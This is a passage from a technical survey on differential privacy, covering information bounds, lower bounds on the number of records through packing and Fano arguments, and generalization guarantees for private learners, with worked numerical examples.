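| Records | Record values | nε | nε²/8 (independent records) | Publishing all counts | Simple cover | Refined cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
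| 1,000,000 | 2 | 100,000 | 1,250 | 13.8 | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 500 | 6.25 | 485 | 714 | 364 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 12,500 | 3.4 million | 14.8 million | 2.4 million |

For a million bits, the cover gives a bound about a hundred times smaller than independence does. In the other two rows, independence gives by far the smallest bound. In the last row, even the refined cover gives a bound more than twice nε, so it is useless there at this ε.

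The number of records needed for the covering bound to fall below the independence bound, nε²/8, depends strongly on |Z|. At ε = 0.1, the simple cover gives the smaller bound from about 5,900 records if the records are bits, but only from about 990,000 if they have 100 possible values. The refined count of boxes lowers the second figure to about 670,000. The gap then keeps growing, because nε²/8 is proportional to n while the covering bound grows logarithmically. The information per record therefore tends to zero, which matters for error bounds based on mutual information.

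If the records are not independent, the nε²/8 bound does not apply, and the only alternative to the cover bound is nε. When nε = 500, the simple cover gives the smaller bound if there are at most 70 record values.

The number of possible records grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label give 2,048 possible records. For a million such records at ε = 0.1, the cover with only the necessary boxes gives a bound of about 12,000 nats. This is about an eighth of nε, but almost ten times the 1,250-nat bound for independent records. Continuous measurements have infinitely many values, so the cover applies only if the learner first rounds them to a limited number of levels.

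## When the output really carries about n epsilon, and how many records a private learner needs

The output can carry far less information than nε when the records are independent or have only a few possible values. When neither condition holds, an ε-DP algorithm can release information proportional to nε. It can never release more than nε, so a task whose output must carry a certain amount of information requires a minimum number of records.

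### Many copies of one record

Suppose each record is one of m symbols, and all n records are copies of a single symbol drawn uniformly at random. The algorithm counts how often each symbol occurs and outputs one symbol, choosing w with probability

exp(ε × count(w)/2) / [sum over all symbols v of exp(ε × count(v)/2)].

This is a case of the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced. In *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners*, Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2014) use it to choose among hypotheses, replacing the count with the number of training examples each hypothesis labels correctly.

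Replacing one record lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the numerator changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Every term in the denominator also changes by at most this factor, and so does their sum. The probability of any symbol therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which makes the algorithm ε-DP. This holds for all neighbouring datasets, whether or not the records are copies.

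If every record is the symbol x, then x has weight e^(nε/2) and each of the other m − 1 symbols has weight 1. For n = 100, ε = 0.1 and m = 16, x has weight 148 and the other symbols have a total weight of 15, so the output is x 91 per cent of the time. The symbol contains ln 16 = 2.77 nats, and someone who sees the output has 0.56 nats of uncertainty left, so the output carries about 2.2 nats. This is almost 18 times the limit of 0.125 nats for independent records, but within the general limit of nε = 10 nats.

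With 16 symbols, the information cannot exceed 2.77 nats, however large n is. For the information to keep growing with n, the number of symbols m must grow too, but not so fast that the combined weight of the wrong symbols far exceeds e^(nε/2). A nearly optimal choice is m = e^(nε/2)/(nε/2), with which the output carries about nε/2 − ln(nε/2) − 1 nats. The table gives values for ε = 0.1.

| Records | Symbols | Output is right | Information (nats) | nε | Limit for independent records |
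|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 91% | 2.2 | 10 | 0.125 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 92% | 6.7 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 10^20 | 98% | 45 | 100 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 10^214 | 99.9% | 492 | 1,000 | 12.5 |

The third row matches the earlier example of 1,000 records that all contain the same encryption key, except that the key is about 66 bits long instead of 128.

The information approaches only nε/2 because the exponential mechanism uses half of ε to favour common symbols and reserves the other half for changes in the denominator, which is the same for every dataset made of n copies of one symbol. The constant in the general bound of nε still cannot be lowered. If randomized response is applied to a single record with m = e^ε/ε possible values, then for large ε the report carries about ε − ln ε − 1 nats, which is 94 per cent of the bound at ε = 100. With n such independent records, the output carries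 the same fraction of nε.

### From required information to required records

Bun and Steinke use datasets of copies to prove lower bounds on the number of records. If an algorithm reports accurately which symbols are common, its output must reveal the copied symbol, and privacy limits that information to nε nats. By Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, guessing the symbol correctly at least half the time requires at least (ln m)/2 − ln 2 nats of information about it, where m is the number of possible symbols. For m = 2^20, about a million, this is 6.24 nats, so at ε = 0.1 the algorithm needs at least 63 records.

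*The Limits of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (McGregor, Mironov and colleagues, 2011) applied this reasoning earlier to two parties who each hold n symbols and exchange messages to compute something from both datasets. The messages must be ε-DP with respect to each party's data. They depend on 2n records, so they carry at most 2nε nats of information about the datasets, which the paper rounds up to 3nε bits. This bound holds for every joint distribution of the two datasets.

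McGregor and colleagues then construct a function of two n-bit strings that changes by at most 1 when one bit changes. A trusted curator who holds both strings can release its value with Laplace noise and an error of about 1/ε. Two parties without a curator must have an error proportional to n if ε is below a certain constant. The construction starts from a yes-or-no function that two parties can compute only by exchanging an amount of information proportional to n. It applies this function to strings from an error-correcting code, any two of which differ in a constant fraction of their positions. The values for "yes" and "no" can therefore lie a constant multiple of n apart, so even a rough estimate is enough to tell which is correct. For small ε, finding the answer would take more information than privacy allows the parties to exchange.

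The bits of such a codeword depend strongly on one another, which the proof requires. If one party's bits were independent given the other party's string, the other party could estimate any function of this kind to within about √n without receiving any messages.

### The packing argument

For many tasks, applying group privacy directly to events gives a better lower bound than mutual information. Suppose there are M datasets of n records each, s_1 to s_M, and M disjoint sets of outputs, A_1 to A_M, where A_i is the set of acceptable answers for s_i. Suppose also that the algorithm gives an acceptable answer on each dataset with probability at least 1/2.

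Now imagine running it on one fixed dataset s'. Each s_i differs from s' in at most n records, so

P_s'(A_i) ≥ e^(−nε) × P_(s_i)(A_i) ≥ e^(−nε)/2.

The sets are disjoint, so their probabilities on s' add up to at most 1. There are M of them, and therefore

M ≤ 2e^(nε), or n ≥ (ln M − ln 2)/ε.

For M = 2^20 and ε = 0.1, this requires 132 records, about twice as many as the argument from mutual information.

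For example, suppose all n people in a survey give the same answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, so there are 2^20 possible datasets. An algorithm reports the share of yes answers to each question. If all 20 errors are below one half, rounding each share to 0 or 1 recovers the common answers, so a report that is accurate for one dataset is wrong for every other. A private algorithm that achieves even this crude accuracy half the time needs at least 132 people. Without privacy, one person would be enough.

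For the simpler task of naming one copied symbol out of 2^20, the exponential mechanism is right at least half the time with 278 or more records. A mechanism that may decline to answer needs only 169, so the minimum of 132 is not far from what an algorithm can achieve. This mechanism outputs symbol w with probability c × e^(−ε(n − count(w))), for a constant c, and otherwise outputs "no answer". The formula has no normalizing denominator, so each symbol's probability can change by the full factor e^ε when one record changes. If c is small enough that the total probability of naming a symbol never exceeds e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the probability of "no answer" also changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

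Symbols that fewer people share are harder to find. Bun and Steinke account for this by dividing the dataset into independent blocks and filling each with copies of its own random symbol. Ten equal blocks and 2^20 symbols give about e^123.5 possible sets of ten different symbols. By the packing argument, an algorithm that lists all ten correctly half the time needs at least 1,229 records at ε = 0.1.

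### Packing answers to queries and populations

The reference dataset can be fewer than n records away. In *On the Geometry of Differential Privacy*, Hardt and Talwar (2009) study algorithms that answer d linear queries, such as how many people have each of d attributes. They represent a database by the number of people of each type, and consider databases within distance d/(2ε) of the empty one. If the possible answers fill a large enough volume, e^d of these databases have true answers that are far apart.

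Suppose the algorithm's average error were much smaller than the gaps between these answers. We could then draw non-overlapping balls around the true answers so that the output lands in the correct ball with probability at least 1/2. On the empty database, the output would still land in each ball with probability at least e^(−d/2)/2. Because the e^d balls do not overlap, their total probability would be at least e^(d/2)/2, which exceeds 1 for d ≥ 2, so the error cannot be that small. For counts of d yes-or-no attributes, Hardt and Talwar conclude that the error in each count must be at least of order d/ε. Laplace noise achieves this order, so no other ε-DP method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

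Packing also limits how well a learner can estimate the population the records come from. If the learner succeeds at least half the time when the training set is random, it must succeed at least half the time on some fixed training set, and the packing argument applies to that set. *Private Hypothesis Selection* (2019) uses this to show that, at a fixed accuracy, its algorithms for choosing among candidate populations need as few records as any ε-DP method, up to a constant factor.

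*Private Hypothesis Selection* points out that requiring an error below α does not always increase the required number of records by a factor of 1/α, because known algorithms need fewer. The extra factor can appear if one central population is close to all the others, since a sample from it then serves as a nearby reference dataset.

*Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) applies packing when each person contributes several observations and the privacy guarantee covers all of them together. The task is to estimate the probabilities of k categories with total absolute error at most α. The paper finds at least (1/(6α))^(k−1) populations that such a learner must tell apart. For 11 categories, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, a learner that succeeds half the time needs at least 275 people. More observations per person reduce the sampling error but do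 not lower this minimum, because all of one person's observations still count as one record.

### Learning by guessing from a fixed dataset

In many learning problems, the same output is acceptable for several datasets, so the sets in the packing argument overlap. Beimel and colleagues handle this overlap for probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner receives examples labelled yes or no by an unknown rule from a known class. With high probability, it must output a hypothesis that mislabels at most a fraction α of new examples.

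If an ε-DP learner succeeds at least half the time with n examples, then for every rule and every population of examples, there is a training set on which it outputs a good hypothesis with probability at least 1/2. Group privacy implies that the same learner, run on n copies of one made-up example, still outputs a good hypothesis with probability at least e^(−nε)/2. After 2 ln 4 × e^(nε) independent runs on those copies, the list of outputs contains a good hypothesis with probability at least 3/4, even though no run used real data. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the list has about 61,000 entries.

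A private learner with few examples is therefore possible only if a short random list, prepared in advance, is likely to contain a good hypothesis for any rule in the class. Beimel and colleagues define the representation dimension of a class as the logarithm of the length of the shortest such list, where a good hypothesis may have an error of up to 1/4. For α up to 1/4, it follows that

n ≥ (representation dimension − 1.02)/ε.

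Conversely, a learner can draw a list at random and use the exponential mechanism to pick the hypothesis that best fits the real examples. At a fixed accuracy, this also requires a number of examples proportional to the representation dimension divided by ε, provided the dimension is not very small. The dimension therefore determines how many examples private learning takes, up to a constant factor.

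A private learner can need far fewer examples if it may output hypotheses from outside the class. Consider the class of rules that label exactly one of 2^d inputs positive. If the learner must output one of these rules, only one is acceptable when the training set is n copies of a single positive example. There are 2^d such training sets, each with a different acceptable rule, so for d = 20 and ε = 0.1 the learner needs at least 132 examples. If it may output other hypotheses, the representation dimension is constant and the number of examples needed does not grow with d.

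The same freedom to output any hypothesis does not help with threshold rules, which label every input on one side of a cutoff as positive. According to *Learning Privately with Labeled and Unlabeled Examples* (2014), the representation dimension of threshold rules is proportional to d, although a constant number of examples is enough without privacy. The paper credits Feldman and Xiao with first proving that pure privacy can require more examples than ordinary learning when the learner may output any hypothesis.

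Beimel and colleagues also show how the required accuracy enters the bound. They change the population so that a fraction of at least 1 − 4α of the examples are the made-up one. A hypothesis with error at most α on the new population has error at most 1/4 on the original one, so the task is no easier. But the training set now usually differs from n copies of the made-up example in at most 8αn places. Since its true label could be yes or no, they use two reference datasets, one for each label. The result is

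n ≥ (representation dimension − 2.41)/(8αε).

At α = 0.01, this is about 12 times the earlier minimum if the dimension is large.

### Samples from similar populations

Suppose a learner receives n records from one of M populations and must identify which. If the populations are similar, the average number of differences between paired samples can replace n in the bound, as in the earlier example with 50 and 51 per cent yes answers. *Differentially Private Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam* (2020) develops this idea for ε-DP algorithms. If no event's probability differs by more than γ between two populations, a suitable pairing leaves at most nγ differences on average. The number of records needed to tell M populations apart is then at least of order

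(ln M)/β + (ln M)/(γε),

where β is the largest KL divergence between two of the populations. The first term is the classical requirement without privacy, and the second is due to privacy.

Lalanne and colleagues derive a version of Fano's inequality with better constants. For any ε-DP algorithm and any way of guessing the population from its output, the largest probability of error over the M populations is at least

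1 − (1 + εD)/ln M.

Here D is roughly the average Hamming distance between samples from two of the populations. The term εD follows from the same reasoning that shows mutual information is at most ε times the average distance between two training sets. Because D is an average over all pairs, adding one easily recognized population hardly weakens the result. The 2020 bound depends on the largest distance between any two populations, so a single outlier can weaken it considerably.

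Suppose a learner must identify which of 2^20 populations its records come from. In each population, a tenth of the people carry a symbol unique to that population, and everyone else's record is blank. Without privacy, seven records are enough to see the symbol more than half the time. At ε = 0.1, a learner that is right half the time needs at least 145 records by the 2020 inequality and at least 327 by Lalanne and colleagues' inequality.

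Lalanne and colleagues also apply their method to estimating the mean of a Gaussian population in d dimensions. Without privacy, the squared error is of order d/n times the variance in each dimension. Under ε-DP, the error is also at least of order d²/(nε)², which is the larger term when n is below about d/ε². For 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the privacy term is larger up to roughly 100,000 records, ignoring constants.

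### A route through a third population

Jourdan and Azize (2025), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification under Differential Privacy*, combine the distance between samples with the KL divergence between populations. Let S be a training set from population P, and let M_P be the distribution of the algorithm's output, averaged over S. Define M_Q in the same way for population Q. Then for every third population L and every way of pairing S with a sample S' from L,

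KL(M_P ‖ M_Q) ≤ ε × average of d(S, S') + KL(L ‖ Q),

where the last term compares the distributions of whole samples. The first term is the cost of changing records so that the sample looks as if it came from L. The second allows for the fact that L and Q may be hard to tell apart even without privacy.

For example, suppose 60 per cent of population P and 50 per cent of population Q answer yes, and ε = 0.1. Comparing the populations directly gives a KL divergence of 0.0201 nats per record, while changing a tenth of the records gives a bound of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Using an intermediate population with 52.5 per cent yes answers gives a smaller bound. Changing 7.5 per cent of the records contributes 0.0075, and the remaining divergence contributes 0.00125, for a total of 0.00875. For 1,000 independent records, the output distributions therefore have a divergence of at most 8.75 nats, compared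 with the general limit of 100.

With L = Q, the bound also improves the result for the 2^20 populations. It allows samples to be paired separately for each two populations, while Lalanne and colleagues have to pair all the samples at once. This lowers D and raises the minimum from 327 to 594 records. Packing gives a higher minimum here, about 1,250 records, because it can use n blank records as the reference dataset, and these differ from a typical sample in only a tenth of the positions. The exponential mechanism needs about 2,800 records.

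Jourdan and Azize developed their bound for trials in which the data determine what happens next. A doctor gives each new patient one of several treatments, sees whether the patient recovers, and eventually stops and recommends a treatment. The output consists of the sequence of treatments and the final recommendation, and it must be ε-DP with respect to the patients' outcomes. For small ε, if the recommendation may be wrong with probability at most r, the average number of patients must be at least about

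(1/ε) × ln(1/(3r)) × [sum over treatments of 1/gap].

The gap is the difference in recovery rate between a treatment and the best one or, for the best treatment, the difference from the second best. For two treatments that cure 60 and 50 per cent of patients, with r = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a minimum of about 3,800 patients, compared with about 375 without privacy. Jourdan and Azize also give an ε-DP algorithm that needs less than eight times their lower bound when r is very small and no two treatments are equally good.

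## What the bound implies for generalization

A model overfits when it does better on the records it learned from than on new ones. It can do this only if it depends on chance features of its training set, so any limit on what the output reveals about that set also limits overfitting.

A loss function measures how badly a model w does on a record. For a classifier, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The training error is the average loss over the n training records, and the true error is the average loss over new records from the same population. The generalization error, or gap, is the true error minus the training error. If a classifier mislabels 5 per cent of its training records and 9 per cent of new ones, the gap is 4 percentage points.

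A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate. A learner that ignores its data has an average gap of zero, but its model may be wrong half the time. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, write the average true error as the average training error plus the average gap, and note that a learner generally cannot make both terms small at once.

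### From mutual information to the average gap

For n independent records from one population, Xu and Raginsky prove that

|average gap| ≤ sqrt(2σ² × I(W;S)/n).

The number σ describes how widely the loss can vary. A random quantity X is σ-sub-Gaussian if, for every number λ,

average of e^(λ(X − average of X)) ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2).

The theorem requires the loss of every fixed model on a random record to be σ-subgaussian, so its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. By Hoeffding's lemma, any loss that stays within an interval of length c is subgaussian with σ = c/2. For classification error, which is 0 or 1 on each record, σ is therefore 1/2, and the bound becomes sqrt(I(W;S)/(2n)).

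The proof compares the real output W with an output W' that has the same distribution P_W but is independent of S. For a fixed model, the gap is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, which makes it σ/√n-sub-Gaussian. The same holds for W', because W' was chosen without looking at S. A standard inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan then limits the effect of replacing W' by W:

λ × average gap of W ≤ I(W;S) + ln (average of e^(λ × gap of W')) ≤ I(W;S) + λ²σ²/(2n).

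Dividing by λ and setting λ = sqrt(2n × I(W;S))/σ proves the theorem for positive gaps, and the same argument with negative λ proves it for negative gaps.

The bound on the generalization gap depends on how much information the output reveals per training record. If the training set is 1,000 independent fair bits and the algorithm publishes all of them, it reveals 0.693 nats per record, and the bound on the gap is 59 percentage points. The bound is the same for a training set of a million bits.

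### Three privacy bounds, three rates

Inserting I(W;S) ≤ nε makes n cancel:

|average gap| ≤ σ × sqrt(2ε).

For classification at ε = 0.1, this is 22 percentage points, whether the learner has a thousand records or a billion.

But the theorem of Xu and Raginsky already assumes independent records, and for those the mutual information is at most nε²/8. Inserting this bound gives

|average gap| ≤ σε/2,

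or ε/4 for classification. At ε = 0.1 the limit falls from 22 points to 2.5. It still does not shrink as n grows, so a learner that wants a vanishing guarantee has to lower ε as it collects more records. With ε = 1/√n, for example, the limit is 1/(4√n), which is 0.25 points for 10,000 records.

A better proof could not make the bound shrink as the training set grows, because a learner that memorizes can be ε-DP and still have a gap that stays constant. Suppose each record consists of an input, drawn from an enormous set, and a label chosen by a fair coin flip. Every model then has a true error of 50 per cent. The learner releases a prediction for every possible input. If the input is in the training set, it predicts the recorded label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and otherwise it flips a fair coin. If an input occurs more than once, the learner uses the more common label and treats a tie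 as if the input were absent. Replacing one record changes the prediction probabilities for at most two inputs, which changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so the learner is ε-DP. At ε = 0.1 it mislabels 47.5 per cent of its training records and 50 per cent of new ones. This gap of 2.5 points does not depend on the number of records, as long as inputs rarely repeat. At ε = 1 the gap is 23 points and the bound is 25.

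If records have only |Z| possible values, inputs must repeat once n is large, and this kind of memorizing stops working. For learners that ignore the order of their records, the covering bound from earlier gives, for ε up to 1,

|average gap| ≤ σ × sqrt(2(|Z| − 1) × ln(1 + eεn)/n),

which goes to zero at a fixed ε. For classification with a million one-bit records and ε = 0.1, it is 0.25 points, barely below the 0.26 points for a learner that publishes the exact counts. With 100 record values, 10 million records bring it to 0.86 points. But with 5,000 such records it is 27 points, and the independence bound of 2.5 is far better.

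Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues compare their bounds with earlier ones for the intensive-care example, in which a patient record has 100 possible values. When ε = 0.6, the covering formula above falls below the bound based on Bun and Steinke's constant once there are about 5,000 records. It falls below nε²/8, which is a quarter of that bound, once there are about 23,000.

None of these three limits holds if the records depend on each other. The information bound I(W;S) ≤ nε still holds, but averaging over n related records need not reduce the fluctuations of the training error, so the limit on the gap becomes σ × sqrt(2nε), which is useful only when nε is small. In the earlier example, the training set is 1,000 copies of one of 10^20 symbols, and a 0.1-DP algorithm recovers that symbol 98 per cent of the time. If the released model predicts that every record equals the symbol it found, its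 training error is about 2 per cent, but its error on a new random symbol is almost 100 per cent.

### From the average to a single run

A limit on the average gap says little about one training run. Large positive and negative gaps can cancel, and a small average can hide an occasional disaster. Xu and Raginsky therefore also bound the size of the gap in a single run. It is at most α with probability at least 1 − β if

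n ≥ (8σ²/α²) × [I(W;S)/β + ln(2/β)].

Dividing the information by β makes the bound much looser. For a training set of a million bits with I(W;S) ≤ 12.5 nats, the gap is below 2.3 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, which is about nine times the limit on the average gap.

Maximal leakage gives a better result because it limits how much more probable any rare event can become. Liu and colleagues combine their bound on it with the inequality

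P(|gap| ≥ η) ≤ 2 × exp(maximal leakage − nη²/(2σ²)).

This bound depends on β only through its logarithm. For the same million bits at ε = 0.1, maximal leakage is also at most 12.5 nats, and the generalization gap stays below 0.28 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

### The made-up dataset as a PAC-Bayes prior

PAC-Bayes bounds also hold with high probability, and they use a reference distribution directly. This distribution, Q, is called the "prior" and the output distribution P_S is called the "posterior", but neither has to come from Bayesian statistics. The only strict requirement is that Q must not depend on S. The output distribution on a made-up dataset s' meets this requirement, and under ε-DP the log-likelihood ratio between P_S and this Q never exceeds nε.

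The original PAC-Bayes bounds, due to McAllester, concern the average error of models drawn from P_S. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use a "single-draw" version, which applies to the one model that the learner actually releases. Write q for its training error and p for its true error. The bound limits the binary KL divergence between them,

kl(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The derivation has three steps. First, form the quantity

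X = e^(n × kl(q ‖ p)) × Q(W)/P_S(W).

When we average X over outputs from P_S, the factor Q(W)/P_S(W) turns this into an average of e^(n × kl(q ‖ p)) over models from Q. Second, since Q does not depend on S, we may hold the model fixed and average over training sets instead. For a fixed model this average is at most 2√n, because its training error is rarely far from its true error. If Q depended on S, this step would fail, since Q could favour models that happen to fit S. Third, Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/β times its average with probability at most β. So with probability at least 1 − β, X is at most 2√n/β, and taking logarithms gives

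kl(q ‖ p) ≤ [ln (P_S(W)/Q(W)) + ln(2√n/β)]/n ≤ ε + ln(2√n/β)/n.

Suppose a classifier from a 0.01-DP learner has a training error of 5 per cent on 10,000 records, and we want 95 per cent confidence. The second term is ln(4,000)/10,000 = 0.0008, so the binary KL divergence is at most 0.0108. The largest p that satisfies this is 0.089, so the true error is at most 8.9 per cent at that confidence level. Increasing n at the same ε lowers this bound only slightly, towards a limit of 8.7 per cent.

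Anyone who can calculate the algorithm's actual log-likelihood ratio can use it in place of nε and get a lower certificate.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call their bound generally stronger than an earlier one by Jung and colleagues, which limits the gap to e^ε − 1 + sqrt(2 ln(2/β)/n). Which bound is stronger depends on the training error, because a binary KL divergence of ε allows a gap of about ε when the training error is zero, but a gap proportional to √ε when it is not. In the example, the earlier bound limits the error on new data to 8.7 per cent, slightly better than the new bound's 8.9. If the training error were zero, the earlier bound would give 3.7 per cent and the new one 1.1.

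### Approximate max-information

The made-up dataset wastes most of what independence offers. Its nε allows for a training set in which every record pushes the log-likelihood ratio up by the full ε, and with independent records this almost never happens. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* takes advantage of this with a version of max-information that may ignore rare events. Let S' be an independent copy of the training set, drawn without reference to W. The β-approximate max-information between S and W is the smallest k for which

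P((S, W) is in E) ≤ e^k × P((S', W) is in E) + β

for every event E. With β = 0, this is ordinary max-information. For an ε-DP algorithm and independent records from one population, the paper proves that

k ≤ nε²/2 + ε × sqrt(n ln(2/β)/2).

To see why, fix an output w and let Y(s) = ln [P_s(w)/P_W(w)]. Changing one record changes Y by at most ε. Over fresh training sets S', the average of Y is at most zero, since the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. McDiarmid's inequality, which controls functions of n independent inputs, then gives

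P(Y(S') ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2t²/(nε²)).

Values of Y much above ε√n are therefore rare. Learning that the output was w multiplies the probability of dataset s by e^(Y(s)), so large values of Y become more likely. But for large t the McDiarmid bound falls faster than e^t grows, and the paper shows that Y still exceeds the stated limit with probability at most β.

For n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.025, the limit is 0.5 + 1.48 = 1.98 nats, compared with nε = 100. This improves the certificate for the classifier above. For a model fixed in advance, the chance that the true error p exceeds the training error q with kl(q ‖ p) > c is at most e^(−nc). Setting c = (1.98 + ln 40)/10,000 = 0.00057 makes this bound 0.025 × e^(−1.98). For the released model, the bound is multiplied by e^1.98 and β is added, which gives 0.025 + 0.025, or 5 per cent. A training error of 5 per cent now certifies a true error of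 at most 5.8 per cent.

For comparison, a model that errs on 5 per cent of 10,000 fresh test records has a certified error bound of 5.6 per cent. The table compares the two methods for private learners at other values of ε, again for 10,000 records, a training error of 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence.

| ε | Certified true error, made-up dataset | Certified true error, approximate max-information |
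|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| 0.01 | 8.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 20.7% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 51.1% |

Approximate max-information applies to every kind of bad event, including false positives in statistical tests. Suppose an analyst uses the same 0.01-DP algorithm to choose a hypothesis and then tests that hypothesis on the same 10,000 records. To keep the chance of a false positive at 5 per cent, the analyst should require a p-value below 0.025 × e^(−1.98), or 0.35 per cent. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) shows how to derive a p-value correction from a bound on mutual information alone, by first converting it into a bound on max-information.

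### A prior learned privately from the training set

Another drawback of using a made-up dataset to choose the prior Q is that it contains no information about the task, so the learner's output distribution may be far from Q. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, let the prior depend on the real training set, provided that an ε-DP algorithm chooses the prior. The algorithm that produces the final model need not be private.

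Call the private prior Q_S. For a prior fixed in advance, the PAC-Bayes bound fails on only a small fraction of training sets. Because Q_S depends on S, the failure probability may be up to e^k times larger, plus a small allowance, where k is the approximate max-information. Asking for a failure probability e^k times smaller at the start compensates for this, and costs k/n in the bound. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − β,

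kl(q ‖ p) ≤ [KL(P_S ‖ Q_S) + ln(4√n/β)]/n + ε²/2 + ε × sqrt(ln(4/β)/(2n)),

where q and p are now averages over models drawn from P_S. The last two terms pay for the dependence of the prior on the data. A smaller ε reduces them, but it also makes the prior noisier, which tends to move it away from P_S and raise the KL divergence.

Dziugaite and Roy tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, using 50,000 for training and holding out 10,000. They trained a fully connected network with 600 units in each hidden layer. Their private algorithm draws the network's weights with probability density proportional to e^(−τ × average training loss), a form of the exponential mechanism. A larger τ gives a closer fit to the data but less privacy, since ε = 2τΔ/n for a loss with range Δ. They modified the training loss to cap it at 4.

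In the first stage they trained with τ = 1,000, which corresponds to ε = 0.16, and centred a normal prior on the resulting weights. In the second stage they continued training with a larger τ and a penalty for moving away from those weights. At ε = 0.16 and 95 per cent confidence, the privacy terms add only 0.014 to the bound on binary KL divergence, though nε is 8,000 nats.

They compared the result with a PAC-Bayes bound by Lever and colleagues, which depends on the learner only through τ and holds for every population. That includes populations with random labels, on which the network overfits badly once τ exceeds the number of training images. Any such bound must therefore be useless at large τ, even when the labels are real and the network does well.

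| τ in the second stage | Error on held-out images | Bound with private prior | Bound by Lever and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | 100% |

At τ = 300,000 both bounds reach 100 per cent. Held-out error decreases from the top of the table to the bottom while the private-prior bound increases, so the bound doesn't help identify the best network. This is partly because the estimate of the KL divergence is far too high. Dziugaite and Roy computed it from 100,000 samples of the prior, and in a space with so many dimensions almost none of these samples land near a good network.

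The experiment also departs from the theorem, because nobody can sample exactly from the private distribution for a neural network. Dziugaite and Roy instead used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each ordinary gradient step. Its distribution approaches the private one over time, but this does not prove pure ε-DP after any finite number of steps. They do prove that a prior centred close to a private one also works if the bound includes an extra term. To apply this result, they had to assume that the sampler had come close enough, which they could not measure. The percentages in the table are therefore not proven bounds. No bound fell below the held-out error, but Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge that the bounds may simply have been loose enough to hide a failure of this assumption.

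In *PAC-Bayes Learning Bounds for Sample-Dependent Priors*, Awasthi, Kale and colleagues compute the prior deterministically from S instead of choosing it at random. They require that priors from neighbouring training sets assign every model probabilities within a factor e^ε of each other. Drawing one model from such a prior is ε-DP, but releasing the prior itself need not be. By group privacy, a single fixed prior can replace all the others while adding at most nε to the KL term, so the generalization gap is at most of order sqrt(KL/n + ε), apart from logarithmic terms. If the prior probability of every model has a lower limit, a second argument replaces ε in this bound with roughly ε².

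### When nε is large and the model does not overfit

All these results show that a small ε implies a small generalization gap, but a large ε does not show that there is any gap. If a learner that outputs classifiers has an average gap of 10 percentage points on independent records, it cannot be ε-DP for any ε below 0.4.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 ready-made classifiers and picks the one with the fewest errors on 10,000 records. This deterministic choice is not ε-DP for any finite ε, so nε gives no limit on the information it carries about the records. But with only 1,000 possible outputs, it carries at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. Xu and Raginsky's theorem then limits the average gap between the chosen classifier's error rates on these records and on new data to at most 1.9 percentage points.

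The generalization gap can be small even when the mutual information is infinite. The exact average of n normally distributed measurements carries infinitely many nats about the training set, because it is a continuous quantity with no noise. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) replaces I(W;S) with the information about each record separately, and bounds the average gap by the mean of sqrt(2σ² × I(W;S_i)) over the n records. The exact average carries only (1/2) ln [n/(n − 1)] nats about any one measurement, which is 0.0005 for n = 1,000. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average gap is then at most 1.6 percentage points. This does not improve the general limit for private learners, since ε-DP allows ε²/8 nats about each record and the result is again σε/2.

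Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give an example in which most bounds based on KL divergence fail, but an older method, which measures how much the loss can change when one training record changes, can still be used to prove that the learner generalizes. The per-record bound also fails in a simpler case, where a learner trains a classifier and then stores a copy of the training set in a part of the model file that the classifier never reads. The file reveals every record, so the learner provides no privacy, and the mutual information between the file and the training set is as large as possible. The stored copy doesn't affect the classifier's predictions, so the generalization gap stays the same.

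## What remains when the privacy guarantee is only approximate

The limits so far assume pure differential privacy, which the standard private training method for neural networks, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), does not provide. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, and no amount of Gaussian noise keeps every log-likelihood ratio within a fixed ε. DP-SGD therefore has weaker guarantees. One of them, (ε, δ)-DP, does not limit mutual information, but others do.

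### Gaussian noise in deep learning

At each step, DP-SGD takes a batch of training records and computes the gradient of the loss for each record. It clips any gradient longer than a threshold ζ to length ζ, so that no single record can move the model far. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σζ to each coordinate of the sum, and uses the result to update the weights. The number σ is called the noise multiplier.

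Laplace noise would give pure privacy, but it has to grow with the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. For a gradient of length ζ in d dimensions, that sum can be as large as ζ√d, which is 1,000 times the gradient's length for a network with a million weights. Gaussian noise depends only on the length of the gradient, whatever the number of weights.

Its drawback, as the noisy count showed earlier, is that the log-likelihood ratio has no upper limit. If replacing a record moves the centre of the noise from 0 to Δ, the ratio at output w is

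Δw/σ² − Δ²/(2σ²),

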